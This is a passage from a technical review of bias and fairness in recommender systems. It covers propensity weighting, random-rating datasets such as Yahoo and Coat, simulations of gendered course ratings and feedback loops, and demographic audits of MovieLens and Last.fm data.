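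In simulations with these propensities, using part of the table reduced the average error by 14.5 per cent for pairs of a less active user and a less popular item. It also reduced the error by 12.7 per cent for pairs of an active user and a popular item, because the comparison method divides each rating by its propensity, which magnifies the errors in the sparse quarter of the table.

The method requires known propensities and assumes that they follow a single order, so that a more active user is at least as likely as a less active one to rate any item. Observation bias by group and subject can break this assumption, as when women rate more poetry courses than men and men rate more programming courses than women. The guarantee for the method then no longer applies, though the lower limit still does.

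### A penalty that depends on activity

Inverse propensity weighting changes how much each error counts. Chen and Bayati (2021), in *Learning to Recommend Using Non-Uniform Data*, change the regularisation instead. Their method, NU-Recommend, minimises

average squared error on recorded ratings + λ × (sum of the singular values of the weighted table of predictions)

The weighted table multiplies each prediction by a weight that is generally larger for pairs the system is more likely to record. The penalty is therefore stronger for active users, whose many ratings already keep their predictions stable, than for inactive users.

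Chen and Bayati show that other weights can work better than the propensities themselves. They prove an upper limit on the error that depends on how far the weights depart from the propensities and on the rank and largest entries of the weighted table. Their method picks weights intended to lower that limit, using preliminary predictions in place of the unknown true ratings.

The proof's error measure weights each pair by its probability of being recorded. Wang and colleagues object to this kind of measure because large errors on rarely recorded pairs hardly affect it. Chen and Bayati also assume that the chance of recording a rating doesn't depend on the rating's value, although they acknowledge that most real data would violate this assumption.

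They tested the method on the most active quarter of MovieLens users and the most rated quarter of films, a table of 235 users and 420 films with 40,000 ratings. NU-Recommend had an RMSE 0.51 per cent lower than the unweighted method and 1.76 per cent lower than inverse propensity weighting, so inverse weighting did worse than no weighting. This is not a fair test of inverse weighting, since the test ratings were ones that people had chosen to give. But inverse weighting also did worse than no weighting in their simulations, where they knew every value in the table, perhaps because only 1,000 to 2,000 of the 10,000 cells had ratings.

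Chen and Bayati tested fairness by checking whether a user's average error was related to how often that user rated films. With the unweighted method, active users had significantly lower errors. With NU-Recommend, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that NU-Recommend restores fairness between active and inactive users.

The evidence for this is weak. With 235 users, a real relationship could easily fail to reach significance, and the paper reports neither the size of the relationship nor a test of whether it differed between the two methods. Even the least active users in the test came from the top quarter of all users, so the data did not include people who rate very little, who would have the most to gain.

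An example in the paper also shows why activity is a poor substitute for group. Chen and Bayati use two users and two items, but the same numbers could describe two genders and two subjects. Suppose 30 per cent of all ratings are women's ratings of poetry, 20 per cent are women's ratings of programming, and the figures for men are the reverse. Women and men then each give half the ratings, and poetry and programming each receive half, so a method that uses only these totals would estimate 25 per cent for each combination and find no bias to correct. The theory behind NU-Recommend allows for such patterns, but in their simulations Chen and Bayati estimated propensities from the totals because it was faster.

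### Leaving predictions blank

A system could also make no prediction where it has too little evidence. *Partial Matrix Completion* (Kanade, Hazan and Kalai, 2022) gives the example of users and films from two countries, where people rate only films from their own country. No method can reliably predict what people in one country would think of the other's films. If the countries were known, the system could leave those cells blank, but in practice nobody may have identified the groups.

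Their method first predicts the whole table in the usual way. It then considers every table of limited complexity that is close to zero on the recorded cells. Where such a table can be far from zero, the recorded ratings don't determine the predictions. The method keeps the largest set of cells it can find on which all of these tables stay close to zero on average. The choice of cells depends only on which cells have ratings, not on their values.

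If the ratings come at random from some unknown part of the table, Kanade and colleagues prove that the method can complete at least as many cells as that part contains, with an average squared error of at most ε. The number of ratings required is proportional to

rank × (users + items) / ε²

Finding the best set of cells exactly is computationally intractable in general. Their faster version needs more ratings. For a rank of 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas imply about 2,500 times as many, ignoring constants. They have not implemented either version.

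The guarantee covers the average error over all completed cells, so predictions for a small group can still be poor. If ε is 0.01 and a group accounts for 1 per cent of the completed cells, its average squared error could be as high as 1, on a scale where ratings run from −1 to 1. Kanade and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may receive fewer predictions than others, which may itself harm them. A woman who has never rated a programming course would no longer get a misleadingly low prediction for one. But if the system never suggested such courses to her, it would not collect the ratings it needs to make a better prediction.

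### Ratings of randomly chosen songs and coats

To test how well these methods work on real opinions, researchers need ratings for items that people did not choose. Marlin and colleagues collected such ratings in the study of Yahoo's radio service described earlier. They asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The main dataset contains 54,000 ratings from 5,400 people.

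High ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for songs people had chosen to rate. To check whether people had simply rated more harshly in the study, Marlin and colleagues compared the two ratings for around 1,700 user-song pairs that appeared in both sets. They usually agreed well.

Using 400 of the participants, they estimated the chance that a rating of each value would be recorded in normal use:

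| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being recorded | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A 5-star opinion was therefore 16 times as likely as a 1-star opinion to be recorded. Observation also varied by person and song. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) reports that, in a version of the data with 15,400 users, the most active user had rated about 65 per cent of the songs and the least active 1 per cent. The share of users who had rated a given song ranged from 0.4 to 36 per cent. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the highest propensity in these data is at least 20,000 times the lowest, so a few ratings could have very large weights.

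Marlin and colleagues trained two models on the ratings people chose to give and tested them on the random songs. Both models group users by taste, so neither is matrix factorisation. The model that ignored why ratings were missing had an average absolute error of 1.2126, and making it more complex slightly increased the error. The model that used the probabilities in the table had an error of 0.7148, about 41 per cent lower.

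The improvement depended on taking those probabilities from random ratings. When the model had to learn them mainly from the chosen ratings, it still did better than the simple model but did not come close to 0.7148, even with strong hints about the right values. It tended to settle on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a 2.

Schnabel and colleagues ran the corresponding test for matrix factorisation. For the Yahoo data, they estimated one propensity for each star value from 5 per cent of the random ratings and tested on the rest. They also collected a dataset, Coat, by asking 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted in a simulated shop with 300 coats, then to rate 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. For Coat, they estimated propensities by logistic regression from features of the workers and coats.

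| Data | Measure | Standard model | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Mean absolute error | 1.154 | 0.810 |
| Yahoo | Mean squared error | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coat | Mean absolute error | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| Coat | Mean squared error | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Squared error fell by 48 per cent on Yahoo but only 9 per cent on Coat. Much of the Yahoo improvement may have come from lowering predicted ratings overall, since people like most randomly selected songs less than the songs they choose to rate. That would make the predictions more accurate without necessarily improving anyone's list of recommendations.

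The results of Wang and colleagues on the same two datasets support this caution. They compared their model with an otherwise identical one whose weights were all equal. The balancing weights reduced RMSE from 1.034 to 1.011 on Yahoo and from 0.998 to 0.989 on Coat. The squared errors of Schnabel and colleagues on Yahoo correspond to an RMSE of 1.375 without weighting and 0.994 with it, so Wang and colleagues' unweighted model did almost as well as Schnabel and colleagues' weighted one. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues used a different form of regularisation and tuned every model on half of the random ratings. Still, the results suggest that good tuning on random ratings can achieve much of what weighting does.

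Marlin and colleagues randomised which songs people rated, but they did not choose the people at random. Participants had clicked on a link to join the study, and the main data include only those with at least ten earlier ratings. In Coat, every worker rated the same number of items. Neither dataset can therefore show how well a correction works for people who rarely give ratings.

### Debiasing research in 2025 and 2026

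Yahoo and Coat are still standard tests, but newer data come from ordinary use. *ConAlign* (2026) also uses KuaiRand, for which the short-video service Kuaishou inserted millions of randomly chosen recommendations into users' normal feeds. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses Kuaishou's KuaiRec, whose test data come from a group of users who watched almost every video in a set. This nearly full table avoids selection between items, but again not between people.

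Researchers have also begun to use more of the random ratings in training. Schnabel and colleagues needed only 5 per cent of the Yahoo sample to estimate propensities. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024), which corrects for several causes of bias at once, set aside 5 per cent of the random ratings on Yahoo and 20 per cent on Coat. *ConAlign* trains on half of the random ratings in both datasets and 70 per cent of the ratings for items users chose themselves. This may well produce better predictions, but a service without random ratings could not use the method.

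Newer work has strengthened the case against testing on chosen ratings. In experiments on Coat, *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) found a large gap between scores on chosen and random ratings. Random ratings do not always look harder to predict. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) trained and tested several methods separately on chosen and random Yahoo ratings, and all had lower average errors on the random ratings, even though they had far fewer of these to learn from. This may be because most randomly selected songs get low ratings, which are easy to guess.

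### Error by demographic group

Marlin, Schnabel, Wang and their colleagues average their results over the whole test set and do not separate the error by gender, age or any other demographic group. Two later papers on the same data also report only overall averages. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* uses three kinds of average error, while *StableDR* (2022), which aims to make doubly robust estimation less sensitive to very small propensities, uses squared error and three measures of ranking. Chen and Bayati come closest to comparing groups, but they compare users by activity.

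A breakdown would matter because a correction can fix the overall average while widening the gap between women and men, as the programming example shows. The propensities that Schnabel and colleagues used for Yahoo depend only on the star value, as in that example.

Coat would allow such a breakdown because Schnabel and colleagues recorded each worker's gender, age group and location, which they used to estimate propensities. With 16 random ratings from each worker, a group of 145 would have 2,320 test ratings. If errors follow a bell curve, the standard error of the group's mean squared error would be about 0.03, well below the overall improvement of 0.109 from weighting. A group of ten workers would have only 160 test ratings and a standard error of about 0.12, which is too large for a useful comparison with other groups.

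## Simulations in which the true preferences are known

In a simulation, even a small group can have plenty of test ratings, because the researcher sets everyone's preferences, decides which ratings the model sees, and can check every prediction against the true preferences. Stefancova, All and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Generation via Latent Factor Simulation for Fairness-aware Re-ranking* that simulation also lets researchers study protected groups without handling sensitive personal data.

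### Four types of student and three types of course

Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses, with every rating either +1 (like) or −1 (dislike). The students belong to the four types described earlier. Some courses teach STEM, some tend to appeal to women, and some tend to appeal to men. The chance that a student likes a course depends only on the two types:

| Chance of liking | Courses appealing to women | STEM courses | Courses appealing to men |
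|---|---|---|---|
| Women who don't enjoy STEM | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Women who enjoy STEM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy STEM | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Men who don't enjoy STEM | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The chance that a student rates a course is either 0.4 throughout or follows a biased pattern:

| Chance of rating | Courses appealing to women | STEM courses | Courses appealing to men |
|---|---|---|---|
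| Women who don't enjoy STEM | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Women who enjoy STEM | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy STEM | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men who don't enjoy STEM | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The population also has two versions. In the even one, each type makes up a quarter of the students. In the imbalanced one, women who don't enjoy STEM and men who do make up 40 per cent each, and the other two types 10 per cent each. This gives four schemes: no bias, biased observation, a biased population, and both. For each scheme, Yao and Huang ran standard matrix factorisation on five random datasets and compared its predictions for the unrated pairs with the expected ratings. The expected rating is +0.6 where the chance of a like is 0.8, and −0.6 where it is 0.2.

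In the imbalanced population, the small groups are minorities within each gender: the 40 women who enjoy STEM and the 40 men who don't. All four schemes have equal numbers of women and men, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when women as a whole are rare.

### The order of unfairness

Squared error and the four measures that Yao and Huang proposed were all lowest without bias, higher with biased observation, higher again with a biased population, and highest with both. One reviewer of Yao and Huang's paper thought the difference between the two biases deserved more study, since observation bias may be fixable while population bias would need deeper changes, if it can be fixed at all.

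The observation schemes also differ in how many ratings they produce. The chances in each row of the biased table add up to 0.9, compared with 1.2 when every chance is 0.4. If there are 100 courses of each type, a student rates 90 courses on average instead of 120, so part of the harm from biased observation may come from having a quarter fewer ratings. The result for the biased population is more secure, because the model did worse there than under biased observation despite having more ratings.

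The biased table also fits poorly with the scenario it is meant to represent, in which women who would enjoy STEM rarely get the chance to rate it. In the table, these women rate 40 per cent of STEM courses, the same as without bias, and only women who don't enjoy STEM rate fewer. In the even population, women's recorded STEM ratings would average +0.2 although their true average is 0, making women look keener on STEM than they are.

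In the table, men who dislike STEM rate more STEM courses than men who like it. Yao and Huang's *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (2017), a shorter workshop version of the paper, swaps the two rows for men. Both versions report the same scores for the most biased scheme, so it isn't clear which table the scores came from.

Non-parity rose sharply with biased observation but seemed unaffected by the biased population, so it did not follow the order common to the other measures. Yao and Huang argue that a high non-parity score need not indicate unfairness, since the recorded ratings of women and men already differ.

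That argument is sound, but it doesn't explain the pattern. With 100 courses of each type, women's true ratings in the imbalanced population average −0.12 and men's +0.12. Perfect predictions would have a non-parity of 0.24, compared with 0 in the even population. Biased observation alone creates a gap of only about 0.10 in the recorded ratings. If non-parity did stay flat when the population became imbalanced, either the model failed to reproduce a real difference or the code differed from the printed design.

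### How imbalance weakens the second pattern

The expected ratings help explain why a biased population does harm. Suppose there are 100 courses of each type and the model has no offsets and is given every expected rating. Women and men have exactly opposite ratings for the gendered courses, so one pattern accounts for all of those ratings. A second pattern separates students who enjoy STEM from those who don't, so the table of expected ratings has rank two.

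In the even population, gender and enjoyment of STEM are unrelated. The singular values are about 170 and 120, and the second pattern has a third of the total squared strength. In the imbalanced population, four fifths of men enjoy STEM and four fifths of women don't, so gender already predicts most STEM ratings. The strongest pattern takes over part of the work of the second, whose share becomes

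(3 − √(1 + 8ρ²)) / 6

where ρ is the correlation between being a man and enjoying STEM. It is 0 in the even population and 0.6 in the imbalanced one, which reduces the share from 33 to 17 per cent. The singular values are then about 189 and 86.

The table shows the predicted ratings for STEM courses, first from a model that keeps one pattern and then from a model that keeps both but has a regularisation penalty.

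| | Truth | One pattern, even | One pattern, imbalanced | Two with penalty, even | Two with penalty, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who enjoy STEM | +0.60 | 0 | −0.22 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Women who don't | −0.60 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Men who enjoy STEM | +0.60 | 0 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +0.38 |
| Men who don't | −0.60 | 0 | +0.22 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

With one pattern and an even population, the model can't predict anyone's taste for STEM. With an imbalanced population, it predicts the two large groups well but gets the sign wrong for the two small ones. Its prediction for women who enjoy STEM is 0.82 too low, but its average prediction for all women is only 0.09 too low, so a measure based on gender averages would miss most of the harm.

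### Why two dimensions were not enough

A model with two dimensions could represent both patterns, and Yao and Huang used two-dimensional vectors when they tested their fairness penalties. The standard model still did badly in those tests under the most biased scheme, so too low a rank cannot be the whole explanation. Shrinkage, noise and unfinished training could each have contributed, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

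Shrinkage alone could do considerable harm. Yao and Huang set λ to only 0.001, but their objective averages the squared errors instead of adding them up, so for a full table of 120,000 ratings the penalty takes 60 off each singular value. The second pattern's singular value falls by half in the even population, from 120 to 60, and by 70 per cent in the imbalanced one, from 86 to 26. As the last two columns of the table show, the prediction for women who enjoy STEM drops from +0.30 to +0.10. With offsets, which this objective doesn't penalise, the drop is smaller, from about +0.36 to +0.18.

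If each small group made up less than about 5 per cent of the students instead of 10, the penalty would remove the second pattern completely in the version without offsets.

But this kind of shrinkage doesn't raise the overall error. As long as both patterns remain, the average squared error is (60² + 60²) / 120,000 = 0.06 in either population. Imbalance only moves the error from the large groups to the small ones. Yao and Huang found that the overall error also rose, so something besides shrinkage probably contributed.

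Noise is one possibility, because the model trains on likes and dislikes that vary around the expected ratings with a standard deviation of 0.8. By the usual approximation for random tables, this noise alone would produce singular values of up to about 30 if students rated every course, or about 47 if they rated 40 per cent. Both are below 86, so noise would blur the second pattern but shouldn't hide it.

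The data also contain enough evidence about individual students. A woman who enjoys STEM rates about 40 STEM courses and likes about 32 of them. Anyone who knew which courses were STEM could estimate her average rating for them from her own ratings alone, with a standard error of about 0.13.

Training may also have stopped too soon. Gradient training learns strong patterns first, so stopping early would leave a pattern of strength 86 less completely learned than one of strength 120. The conference paper reports 250 training steps and the workshop version reports 500, yet their scores match to the last digit, so one of the two step counts is presumably a mistake.

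The standard model seems to have fit the data poorly. Under the most biased scheme, its mean squared error was 0.317. Predicting 0 for every student and course would give 0.36, so the model had learned very little. Adding a penalty on value unfairness reduced the error to 0.130 with the same vector length, which implies that the ratings contained much more information than the standard model had extracted. One could measure how much each cause matters by training without a penalty until the error stops falling, first on the expected ratings and then on noisy ones.

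Most of the unfairness in that test was overestimation (0.544) rather than underestimation (0.107). The gendered courses probably account for much of the overestimation. With both biases, women supply about 86 per cent of the ratings for courses that appeal to women, so the average recorded rating is about +0.43. A model that predicted this average for everybody would be 0.17 too low for women and 1.03 too high for men. This is a real error for people who seldom rate a kind of course, but it differs from the paper's main example, in which the model underestimates how much women like STEM.

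### Equal groups with different tastes

Cho and colleagues ran a cleaner simulation with 300 men, 300 women and 400 courses. Half the courses are a kind men prefer, and the other half are a kind women prefer. Each gender has ten sets of likes and dislikes, and each student gets one of their gender's sets at random. The table therefore has rank at most 20, which is the rank of the model, and the ratings contain no noise.

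The paper uses "population imbalance" to mean a difference in taste between two equally large groups. In the first three rows below, students have a 40 per cent chance of liking the courses their own gender prefers and a lower chance of liking the others, and the system observes 20 per cent of all ratings. In the last three rows, the chance of a like is always 40 per cent, but the system observes only 1 to 3 per cent of students' ratings of courses the other gender prefers. The final column shows the DEE (the measure of unequal exposure) that perfect predictions would produce.

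| What differs between preferred and other courses | RMSE | Value unfairness | DEE | DEE if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking: 40% and 10% | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.586 | 0.6 |
| Liking: 40% and 20% | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.379 | 0.4 |
| Liking: 40% and 30% | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.195 | 0.2 |
| Observation: 20% and 1% | 0.889 | 0.465 | 0.120 | 0 |
| Observation: 20% and 2% | 0.842 | 0.299 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Observation: 20% and 3% | 0.803 | 0.225 | 0.078 | 0 |

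When only tastes differ, the predictions are nearly perfect and DEE is close to the value that perfect predictions would give. The model reproduces the difference that the researchers put in, which is not a failure of matrix factorisation.

The result also suggests that a small group can do well under good conditions. The model learns every set of tastes, even though each belongs to only about 5 per cent of the students. However, the model has enough dimensions, and no set is much more common than the others, so none competes with a large majority.

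Observation bias increases the error far more. The RMSE is 0.889, not much better than the 0.98 from always predicting the overall average. Much of the necessary information is missing. About 30 students share each set of tastes, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of rating a given course, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them has rated it.

But the bias also cuts the number of ratings from about 48,000 to 25,000, and a table of this size and rank has 19,600 free values to estimate. Some of the error would therefore occur even if the remaining ratings were spread evenly. A run with 25,000 evenly spread ratings would separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which ratings are missing.

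### Minority users who also like popular things

In the simulations above, a single vector can describe each person's tastes if it is long enough. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, studied people whose tastes may not fit in one vector. They gave each of 20,000 simulated users two vectors, one per interest. A user's true rating of an item is the higher of the two dot products, so a person can love an item that matches either interest.

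The 500 items cover five topics, one of which is unlike the others. A minority, made up of a fifth of the users, like this topic and one mainstream topic about equally. Everyone else likes two mainstream topics. Guo and colleagues trained ordinary matrix factorisation, with one vector per user, on a noisy sample of 10 per cent of the ratings.

More than 99 per cent of the items in the minority users' top two recommendations came from the minority topic. Based on their true preferences, the figure should have been about 45 per cent. No minority user received items from two different topics, although 30 per cent of the pairs should have been mixed.

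Fedorova and colleagues derive the opposite outcome, in which minority users receive only popular items. The results probably differ because of the size of the minority's pattern. A topic that 4,000 people like is strong enough for the model to keep, but because most other users dislike it, the model places its items far from the mainstream ones. One user vector can't be close to both, so the model treats people who like the minority topic as if they liked nothing else.

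Longer vectors may not solve this problem. Guo and colleagues increased the vector length to as much as 128 in another simulated dataset, where all users had two randomly chosen interests. RMSE improved, but the model still rarely recommended dissimilar items together. Suitable vectors usually existed at the greater length for hypothetical users who liked exactly two items, so the researchers suggest better training methods might help.

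They propose giving each user several vectors and scoring an item by the best match. They prove that with at least as many vectors as places in the list, any set of items can appear together, provided that each could appear alone. The proof is almost immediate, since each vector can be chosen to suit one item. It shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that a model would find them from sparse ratings. The simulation also favours this remedy, because the true ratings follow the same rule.

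### Recommendations that become training data

A recommender also influences which ratings it collects next. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of this process in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), starting from real MovieLens data. The dataset has 753,769 ratings from 4,331 men and 246,440 from 1,709 women.

In each round, a model recommends films to everyone, and simulated users choose from their lists. A film near the top is more likely to be chosen, whatever it is. The researchers add the choices to the data with invented ratings and retrain the model. They tested three methods: a factorisation method called Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), one that compares each user with the 50 most similar users, and one that recommends the most popular films.

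With all three methods, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. It rose most steeply with BPR, which had started with fairly varied recommendations. To track taste, Mansoury and colleagues measured how far the share of each genre in a person's recorded films moved from its starting value. The shares moved significantly further for women than for men. The two groups' genre shares also became much more alike, mainly because women's moved towards those of the original population, in which men had supplied three quarters of the ratings.

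The researchers conclude that feedback affects the minority more. They specify that it changes the record of people's tastes, not the tastes themselves. This could still do harm, because later recommendations depend on the record. But the experiment doesn't include true preferences for the new choices, so it can't show whether recommendations became less accurate for women.

It also doesn't establish that being a minority caused the larger shift. Women had rated 144 films on average and men 174, so the same number of new films changes the average woman's record more. If everyone added one film per round, the new films would make up 12 per cent of the average woman's record and 10 per cent of the average man's. Women's tastes may also have been further from the most popular films to begin with. Repeating the simulation with equal numbers of men and women, matched by how many films they had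 rated, would help to separate these causes. The result is also not specific to matrix factorisation, since the popularity list has the same effect without modelling individual tastes.

Simulated users who choose by position alone are unrealistic, but they can be a useful test. Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021) use them in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* because if users with no preferences drift towards popular items, the recommender must be responsible. They also simulate users with a preference of adjustable strength to see how well the system responds. In their view, building realistic users is at least as hard as building a good recommender, so they design simple ones that reveal extreme behaviour. This approach can show how a system might affect someone, but not how many people it would affect.

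Later simulations give users more independence. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates users who sometimes choose according to a personal model, fitted to their earlier behaviour, and sometimes from the system's recommendations. In a comparison of men and women, this would let women's own tastes counteract some of the drift that Mansoury and colleagues found.

Feedback doesn't always make bias worse. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) simulated a service with 1,000 users and a single item, using logistic regression instead of matrix factorisation. In one version, one of two equally large groups was less interested in the item. When users who didn't receive the recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to the current membership, this group shrank from 504 people to 89. In another version, both groups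 were equally interested, but the system initially underestimated one group's interest. The underestimate disappeared as the system collected accurate data on clicks.

### Invented preferences and real ones

*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) describes simulation as a way to test recommenders "under specific assumptions", and those assumptions can determine the result. Cho and colleagues gave each gender ten shared sets of tastes and the model 20 dimensions, and found that differences in taste hardly affected accuracy. When Guo and colleagues gave people two interests each, an ordinary model failed to recommend both to minority users. These experiments can't show which kind of preferences people really have, or how common the problem is.

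The simulated conditions can also be much more extreme than those in real data. Cho and colleagues estimated what their simulation's settings would be for two real datasets. The table compares how often users rate items of each kind.

| Chance of rating | Men, items men prefer | Men, items women prefer | Women, items men prefer | Women, items women prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, strongest bias | 20% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
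| MovieLens | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Last.fm | 0.54% | 0.11% | 0.36% | 0.38% |

The strongest simulated bias is a ratio of 20 to 1. In real data, the ratio for men is about 1.4 to 1 on MovieLens and 5 to 1 on Last.fm, and women on Last.fm rate both kinds of item about equally often. But real data are far sparser. Each student in Yao and Huang's simulation rates 30 to 40 per cent of the courses, so the model has much more evidence about each person than most recommenders have. The simulated harm could therefore be larger or smaller than the real harm.

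Matching a simulation to real data would make it more realistic only in the respects that the data record. Cho and colleagues can count how often men and women rate each kind of film, but their estimates of how much each gender likes those films come from the ratings people chose to give. A simulation built on those estimates would treat any selection bias in the ratings as true preference.

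## Audits of real rating data by gender, age and country

Audits use records of real people rather than simulated preferences, so the differences between groups in taste and activity are real. However, nobody knows what these people would think of items they have never tried.

Researchers run most audits offline, on stored data rather than a live service. They hide some of each user's interactions, train a model on the rest and have it rank the items missing from that user's training data. The closer the hidden items are to the top, the higher the user's score. The researchers then average the scores by gender, age group or country and compare the averages.

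A single average over all users mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose 72 per cent of users are men, as on MovieLens. Model A scores 0.20 for men and 0.16 for women, while model B scores 0.19 and 0.18. Model A does better on the overall average, by 0.189 to 0.187, but model B does better if the two groups count equally, by 0.185 to 0.180.

### Early audits of films and music

Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, calculated both kinds of average for two datasets, MovieLens 1M and Last.fm. MovieLens 1M, which Mansoury and colleagues used in their simulation, contains film ratings from people who had joined the site by 2000. The Last.fm data contain the play counts of 359,347 listeners for 294,015 artists. Men are the majority in both datasets. The largest age group is 25 to 34 on MovieLens and 18 to 24 on Last.fm.

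The study compared matrix factorisation with vectors of 40 numbers, two methods based on similar users or similar items, and a plain popularity list. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, in which a user counts as 1 if the highest-ranked hidden item is first in the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Several methods did better for the largest groups, and the gaps were small but could still affect the choice of model. On Last.fm, one version of the item-based method was better for some age groups and another version for others.

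The result changed when Ekstrand and Pera used a test designed to cancel the advantage of popular items. Several smaller groups, especially age groups, then scored substantially higher than the larger ones. In an ordinary test, popular items make up much of the hidden test data, and the largest groups have the most influence on what is popular. Which group appears worse off can therefore depend on the test, and Ekstrand and Pera considered it an open question which test better reflects people's experience.

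In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) followed with a fuller audit of films and music. They found differences between demographic groups in both datasets, but these did not always match the sizes of the groups. According to *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021), the differences between women and men were significant in both datasets, and those between age groups were significant in one.

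Neophytou and colleagues repeated the analysis using matrix factorisation with vectors of 50 numbers, and also compared countries. Accuracy was lower for women than for men and fell steadily with age. People from countries with many users in the data got better recommendations than people from countries with few.

The paper reports whether these gaps are statistically significant but doesn't give their sizes as numbers. Charts in an earlier version show the group effects on a scale marked in steps of 0.02, which suggests gaps of a few hundredths. Significance is a poor guide to size in a large dataset. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.38, as in a Last.fm test by Rampisela and colleagues, a gap of only 0.005 between two groups of 100,000 listeners would be statistically significant, at about three times its standard error.

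A newer Last.fm dataset, LFM-2b, contains two billion listening records from more than 120,000 people. *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2021) used part of it to test several collaborative filtering methods and also found significant differences between women and men. Resampling the women's data reduced these differences only slightly.

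The results for gender and country fit the idea that small groups get worse predictions, but the results for age fit it less well. If accuracy falls steadily with age, teenagers get more accurate predictions than the adults who supply most of the data, even though teenagers are a small minority in these datasets.

### Usage and popular tastes

Neophytou and colleagues found that how much a person uses the service and how popular the items in their history are both predict accuracy better than demographics do. These two factors differ between demographic groups, so they could account for some of the gaps in accuracy between them.

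People with more popular tastes don't always get better recommendations. On Last.fm, recommendations are good for people with the most popular tastes, worse for people in the middle, and good again for people with the most unusual tastes. Fans of obscure music may be easy to match because they share favourites, like the niche users on Gowalla. People in the middle may like a little of several kinds of music and not closely resemble any other user.

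*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) found a different pattern. This audit took 3,000 users each from Last.fm, MovieLens and MyAnimeList, a site about Japanese animation, and divided each site's users into three groups of 1,000 by how much they favour popular items. The table shows the average absolute error of a version of matrix factorisation with no negative numbers in its vectors.

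| Site | Rating scale | Low interest in popular items | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | 1–1,000 | 42.47 | 34.03 | 41.14 |
| MovieLens | 1–5 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| MyAnimeList | 1–10 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The group with the least interest in popular items has the largest error on all three sites, though the differences for films and animation are small. Each group contains a third of the users, so group size can't explain this. People who avoid popular items have fewer items in common with everyone else, so the model has less evidence about each item.

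In Kowald's study, the middle group on Last.fm does best, whereas it did worst in the audit by Neophytou and colleagues. The results may differ because Kowald's study measured how closely the model predicts listening on a scale of 1 to 1,000, while the earlier audit scored rankings. A model can rank a devoted fan's favourite bands correctly and still predict poorly how often that fan plays them.

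Kowald also measured popularity lift, which compares the average popularity of the recommended items with that of the items in the group's histories. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens, the lift was 0.57 for the low-interest group and 0.22 for the high-interest group, meaning that the recommended items were on average 57 and 22 per cent more popular than those in the groups' histories.

Part of this contrast comes from how the lift is calculated. If the recommended films had an average popularity of 0.4 for everyone, the lift would be 1.0 for a person whose own films averaged 0.2, but only 0.14 for someone whose films averaged 0.35. The low-interest group also received the recommendations that least matched the genres in its history, which is a more direct sign of poor service.

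Women may be more exposed to popularity bias. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) compared the popularity of recommended music with that of the music people already listened to on Last.fm, and found that most of the recommenders it tested intensified the bias for women.

### Does usage explain a gap or hide it?

An audit shouldn't necessarily adjust for a variable just because it strongly predicts accuracy. Suppose the accuracy score is 0.30 for every heavy user and 0.20 for every light user. If 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women are heavy users, men average 0.26 and women 0.24. The gap disappears if the audit compares only men and women with the same level of usage.

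If women want to watch fewer films, this adjustment for usage explains the gap. But suppose women and men were equally keen at first, and a third of the women who would have become heavy users lost interest because their early recommendations were poor. The figures would be the same, and the adjustment would hide a gap that the recommender had caused. Neophytou and colleagues recognise that usage could be either a cause or an effect of good recommendations, but a dataset of final totals doesn't show which.

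Adjusting for a person's activity before they received any personalised recommendations would be safer than adjusting for their total activity, because the quality of the recommendations can't have affected that early activity. Many datasets begin too late or record too little to allow this adjustment.

Even if usage is purely a cause, the average woman in the example still gets worse recommendations than the average man. Adjusting for usage then helps identify a remedy, since better recommendations for light users of both genders would narrow the gap.

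The test can also create a link between usage and accuracy. If the researchers hide a fifth of each person's items, someone with 200 items has 40 hidden and someone with 20 has 4. Ten random recommendations from a catalogue of 4,000 would then include on average 0.1 of the first person's hidden items and 0.01 of the second's. Hiding the same number of items for everyone avoids this difference.

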